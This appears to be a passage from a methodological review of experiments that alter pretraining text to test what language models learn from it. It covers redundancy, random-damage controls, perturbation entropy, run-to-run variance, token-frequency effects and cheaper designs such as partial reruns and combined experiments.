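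Retraining makes redundancy especially hard to see. When a researcher switches off part of a finished network, the rest has only what it has already learned, but a model trained on altered text has a whole training run to learn the feature from other signals. In a related situation that philosophers call preemption, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. A language model might likewise learn the circle of months from phrases such as "March and April" early in training, and then learn little more from "ski" and "beach". If the month phrases were removed, it would learn the circle from the seasonal words instead, and the two finished models would look alike. This is a conjecture, but comparing finished models could not rule it out.

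Removing a redundant signal may delay a feature without changing the final model, so measurements during training could help. *How many are affected?*, a commentary on Gatto and Campbell's paper, discusses a similar delay in a hypothetical woman who develops liver cancer after four years because of a genetic deletion. Without the deletion, she would have developed it after eight. The deletion therefore raises her risk over six years, but not over two or 12. If the circle were measured only at the end of training, the signal would seem to have had no effect, but measurements at intermediate checkpoints would reveal the delay.

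Redundancy can also bias comparisons between features. Mueller warns that if networks encode some phenomena more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss the causes of the more redundant ones. In training data, a large seasonal vocabulary supports the representation of months, while the link between a country and its capital may have fewer alternative sources. This could be why deleting direct pairs substantially damaged the representation of world capitals in the experiments by Chiang and colleagues. That damage doesn't necessarily mean that direct pairs matter less for months in ordinary training.

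### Different answers for verbs, nouns and preferences

Zhu and colleagues found that, for verbs, losing word order did more damage than losing the neighbouring words, while for nouns the reverse was true. How much each signal matters therefore depends on the kind of word. The model or the test can matter too. Only RoBERTa showed a significant difference between physical and mental verbs after replacement, but it was tested differently from GPT-2, so either the architecture or the measure could be responsible.

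These experiments also lack a text with both shuffled order and replaced words, so the interaction between word order and neighbouring words is unknown. Suppose that shuffling lowered accuracy by 10 points in the original text but by only 3 points in a text with replaced words. The two signals would then be complementary, because order would help mainly when the right neighbours were present. If the second loss were 20 points instead, the signals would be partly redundant, because each would partly make up for the loss of the other.

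The two signals may depend on each other. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) proposes that a learner can use words that often occur together to work out which words are grammatically connected, such as a subject and its verb. Neural networks learned English subject-verb agreement this way, but only with suitable statistics. The strategy worked when the exponent $\alpha$ in Zipf's law was about 1.4. Zipf's law makes the frequency of the $r$-th most common item proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, so at this value the second item is 38% as common as the first. How useful co-occurrence is for learning grammar therefore depends on the frequency distribution of the text. Padovani and colleagues report that their models learned verb meanings before they became reliable at grammar, especially when trained on speech to children. The relative importance of the two signals may therefore change during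 training.

For preferences, the relevant signal depends on the kind of training. When students learned from a teacher's number lists, which contained no animal names, number frequencies alone produced substantial transfer in Pythia but much less in OLMo. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had Pythia students write ordinary text and learn from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its ten most likely next tokens. The text did not mention the preferred animal, but the teacher's probabilities could still favour its name. Removing 43 tokens for animal names from this comparison greatly weakened the transfer of a preference for bears but did not eliminate it. Some of the remaining tokens may still have been related to bears, so this removal, too, may have been incomplete.

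## Controls, side effects and the cost of retraining

Removing a signal incompletely can make it look less important than it is. An edit can just as easily make the signal look more important than it is, by damaging the text in unrelated ways that harm the model. One way to measure the effect of this damage is to train another model on text with the same amount of random damage. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used such a control in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* to study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

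### Random damage as a control

Given a few pairs such as "fly, flew" in its prompt, a model can often give the past tense of another verb. Ordinary text rarely contains such lists, but it contains many phrases that share a pattern, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "infant mortality in 2013". Chen and colleagues suspected that models learn to use examples by predicting the later phrase from the earlier one.

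To find such pairs, they gave GPT-2 one training update on earlier phrases and measured how much better it then predicted the last token of a later phrase. In the pairs with the largest gains, they replaced that last token with a random one. The control text had the same number of random replacements at randomly chosen positions. They continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on each text and tested them on nine simple tasks. The table gives the accuracy above guessing for the three larger models, averaged over the tasks.

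| Further training on | 345 million parameters | 744 million | 1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 34.8 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Text with random tokens replaced | 34.9 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Text with parallel phrases disrupted | 16.7 | 24.3 | 24.0 |

Averaged over all four sizes, disrupting parallel phrases lowered the score by 51.1% and random replacement lowered it by 1.5%. The 1.5% average combines gains and losses. Random replacement raised the scores of the two largest models, so it must have lowered the smallest model's score by about 23%. Comparing the two damaged texts within each model avoids this problem. In the table, disrupting parallel phrases still lowered scores by 52, 43 and 42% relative to random replacement.

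The damaged models could still learn the tasks. After fine-tuning on 128 examples per task, models trained on the two damaged texts scored within half a percentage point of each other.

Replacing an equal number of randomly chosen tokens is an imperfect control, because earlier text helps to predict the last token of a parallel phrase but may help little with a random token. Chen and colleagues therefore also replaced tokens that depended on distant text but weren't part of a parallel phrase, which lowered the score by 17.5%. Losing long-range dependence in general could explain some of the 51.1% drop, but probably not most of it.

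A more serious limitation is that these GPT-2 models had already learned to use examples. A random token at the end of a parallel phrase also teaches a model that the pattern won't continue, and the researchers chose this method to make the models unlearn the pattern. The experiment shows that such text can suppress in-context learning, but not that a new model needs parallel phrases to acquire it. Training from scratch with those tokens left out of the loss would test this better.

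### Text that is harder or easier to predict

A model's loss on a text has two parts:

$$L = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the text's true distribution $p$, the unpredictability that no model can avoid. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the divergence between $p$ and the model's distribution $q$, which measures what the model failed to learn. The extra unpredictability of randomly shuffled text is part of $H(p)$.

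In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) kept the first part constant by using only reversible perturbations, such as one fixed permutation for each sentence length. They trained transformers and LSTMs on 123 altered versions of a news corpus of about 5 million tokens.

The loss still varied greatly, depending on local entropy, which is how unpredictable the next token is given only the few tokens before it. With three preceding tokens, local entropy was 2.92 for the original text and 2.98 for reversed text, but 3.68 for text with tokens permuted within windows of three and 4.60 for text with tokens permuted across whole sentences. This measure accounted for about 92% of the variation in loss. A reversible permutation can therefore make text much harder to learn, without removing any information, by separating tokens that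 help to predict each other.

An edit can also make text easier to predict. Yang and colleagues edited English, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese text so that the determiner, number, adjective and noun in each noun phrase followed a fixed order. All five orders they tried, including two that no known language uses, gave lower perplexity than natural text, although the differences were significant only in English. A random order within noun phrases raised perplexity.

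The researchers suggest that a fixed word order removes natural variation. English usually puts the number before the adjective, but "a beautiful five days" does the reverse. Lower perplexity on fixed-order text may therefore mean only that the text has less entropy. To separate this effect from ease of learning, they recommend controlling for entropy in future comparisons.

Extra symbols can distort a comparison. One perturbation in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* inserts a marker into each sentence and reverses everything after it. The comparison text has the marker in the same place but keeps the natural order, so the marker's predictability can't explain the difference. Across all languages and perturbations, GPT-2 found the natural version easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. In seven of nine languages, it found the natural version no easier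 than text with the first and third tokens swapped, even though that swap often breaks up a phrase.

How much an edit harms performance also depends on the model. When Jia and colleagues moved a grammatical marker four tokens away from its usual place, perplexity rose by 8.1% in GPT-2 but by only 0.2% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

### Fewer useful training predictions

Some edits, such as context truncation, give a model less to learn from even though the number of training tokens stays the same. Truncation leaves the first token of every window without context. In the number experiments by Fu and colleagues, predictions made without context accounted for 1.6% of the total with 64-token windows, 12.5% with 8-token windows and 50% with 2-token windows. The model with 2-token windows made about 5 billion predictions with context, compared with nearly 10 billion for the original model.

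Training on fewer predictions could explain part of the retrained model's lower probe score. To check, researchers could train another model on the original windows but leave a random half of its predictions out of the loss. If that model's probe score stayed near the original model's, the shortage of predictions would not be the cause.

Random replacements spoil more predictions than their number suggests. Suppose a prediction is useful only if the target and three particular earlier tokens are all intact. If 20% of the tokens are replaced independently, the share of useful predictions is

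$$0.8^4 \approx 41\%$$

Clustered replacements would spoil fewer predictions, because several would often affect the same one. A close control therefore has to match both the number and the spacing of the replaced tokens.

### Unfamiliar test text

A model trained on altered text may fail a test just because normal sentences are new to it. Zhu and colleagues' reversed ranking of nouns and verbs helped to address this problem. A more general solution is to alter the test text in the same way as the training text, as *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* does.

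Yang and colleagues also tested models on pairs of natural and altered sentences, checking whether each model gave the higher probability to the word order it had trained on. If only familiarity mattered, models trained on natural text and models trained on altered text would favor the order they had trained on equally often. For the two noun-phrase orders that no known language uses, the models trained on natural text did so more often in all four languages. The perplexity scores had not shown this difference.

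Probing the embeddings avoids the problem because it needs no test sentences. A researcher who compares hidden states should use both natural and altered sentences.

### Differences between training runs

Even identical training runs can produce different models. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of pretraining from the same parameters, with the same text in the same order. The results still varied, which they attribute to how the computation is distributed across GPUs.

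The variation between runs was large enough to mislead. For one experiment, the researchers selected science questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had just learned to answer, so the original model's accuracy on them was 100% by definition. When they repeated the same stretch of training without changing the text, accuracy averaged 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points over three runs. Anyone who compared an altered run with the original model would wrongly attribute about 22 points of lost accuracy to the edit.

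Replacing documents that one search method had identified as relevant lowered the average to 70.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.9^2 + 1.6^2}{3}} \approx 3.0$$

The loss of 8.0 points is 2.7 standard errors, which is weaker evidence than it would be in a large sample because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. With another set of science questions and another search method, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 50.6%, far more than the variation between runs could explain.

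The perturbation can also vary by chance. Someya and colleagues used 20 random seeds for their permutations and five for training, so their result doesn't depend on a single permutation. The computing time reported in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* corresponds to about 81 runs, or one for each of nine versions of nine languages. Some of the small differences between its natural and altered texts might therefore change direction with another seed.

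### Frequencies as a variable

Some edits, such as deletion, also change how often tokens occur. Tang and colleagues showed with permuted number lists that it can matter which tokens are common, even when the overall distribution of frequencies stays the same. The distribution itself can matter too. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed it in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* to see how models learn to answer questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?"

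The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of text. In the main version, 0.1% of that text was artificial comparisons with correct answers. At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the model's choices from three features: which country the text had mentioned more often, which came first in the question, and which was larger. They measured a feature's importance by how much worse the predictions became without it.

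Ordinary text mentions a few countries very often and most rarely, roughly following Zipf's law. Models trained on such text first favoured the more frequently mentioned country, then the one in a particular position in the question, and finally the correct answer. The preference for frequently mentioned countries peaked after 200 training steps and had faded by step 1,000.

The researchers then made the countries about equally common in the natural text, the artificial comparisons, or both. The frequency phase stayed strong whenever the natural text was Zipfian. It was much weaker when only the natural text was uniform, and it nearly disappeared when both were. The researchers write in their conference abstract that the phase "disappears", which fits only this last case.

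Part of this result follows from the design, because a model can't favour the more common country if all countries are equally common. The more informative finding is that the correct answers emerged earliest when both distributions were uniform. However, Chan and colleagues had to select different passages to even out the frequencies, perhaps fewer about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar. They acknowledge that this change of subject matter could also have affected learning.

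In OLMo 2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, the phases that appeared largely followed the same order. But the researchers didn't alter those models' training text, so only the small models provide causal evidence about frequencies.

### Rerunning part of pretraining

Proper controls multiply the number of training runs, which soon becomes expensive. To save computing time, Nadkarni and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 instead of training from scratch. They restored the model and its optimizer, replaced some of the upcoming documents, and continued training to a later checkpoint. These reruns took 500 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

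Researchers tested whether a model learns facts such as Paris being the capital of France from documents that mention both names. For facts the model had learned during a particular stretch of training, they replaced the documents in which both names appeared, which were 0.5 to 4.7% of the total. Accuracy fell but remained 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact. Replacing every document that mentioned either name prevented the learning completely, but this affected 17 to 44% of the documents.

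Accuracy on all the other facts hardly changed, so general damage to the models from such a large replacement is an unlikely explanation. This control measures how the edit affects other knowledge. It complements the random replacement in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which measures how an equal amount of damage affects the same ability.

The researchers also moved documents with co-occurrences from the next stretch into the current one. The models then learned more of the corresponding facts early, though not all of them. Co-occurrence in recent text therefore helps a model learn a fact, but doesn't fully determine when the model learns it.

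A rerun can't undo what the model learned before the checkpoint. The accuracy that remained after co-occurrences were removed may come from earlier documents, which the researchers left unchanged. Similarly, a model that had already arranged the months in a circle might keep that arrangement through 500 steps without any month pairs, but this wouldn't show that the circle could form without them. Testing that requires starting from a checkpoint saved before the circle appeared or training a new model.

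### Many experiments in one run

Researchers can also save compute by running several experiments in one training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) conducted ten experiments at once while training models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Ten separate runs of that length would have required 2.1 trillion tokens for each model size.

Together the experiments modified 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the text. One added descriptions of fictional people and things to see how often a model has to encounter a fact to learn it. Another added the answers to benchmark questions. Including them four times raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and including them 144 times raised it by 19. Five of the experiments were replications of earlier studies, and all five agreed with the main findings.

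On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, this model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for an otherwise equivalent model without them. Similar overall performance doesn't prove that the experiments left one another alone, though. Write $Y_i^S$ for the result of experiment $i$ when a run includes the set of experiments $S$. The experiments are independent if, for every set $T$ of other experiments,

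$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \quad\text{and}\quad Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T} \quad\text{have the same distribution}$$

Checking every combination of the ten experiments would take far too many runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a checkpoint briefly on the data from one experiment at a time and measured the outcomes of all ten, then did the same with all the data together. They found no significant interactions, although they note that the test doesn't suit their experiment on verbatim memorization. The method did detect a known connection between two science benchmarks. Training on the answers to the easier one raised accuracy on the harder one by 6.2 percentage points.

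Redundant signals would be difficult to detect with this approach. Removing only the links between months, or only the seasonal words, might have no effect on the circle of months because the other signal could sustain it. Removing both could reveal the redundancy, but only if brief extra training were enough to disrupt a circle that the checkpoint already had.

Combining several experiments in one training run works best when a small change to the text has a clear effect. Adding fictional facts suits this approach because they appear nowhere else in the corpus. Removing an ordinary pattern from 1% of the documents does not, because the model can still learn the pattern from the other 99%. Shuffling every sentence or cutting the whole corpus into two-token windows would change the text for all the other experiments, so changes on that scale need their own training runs.
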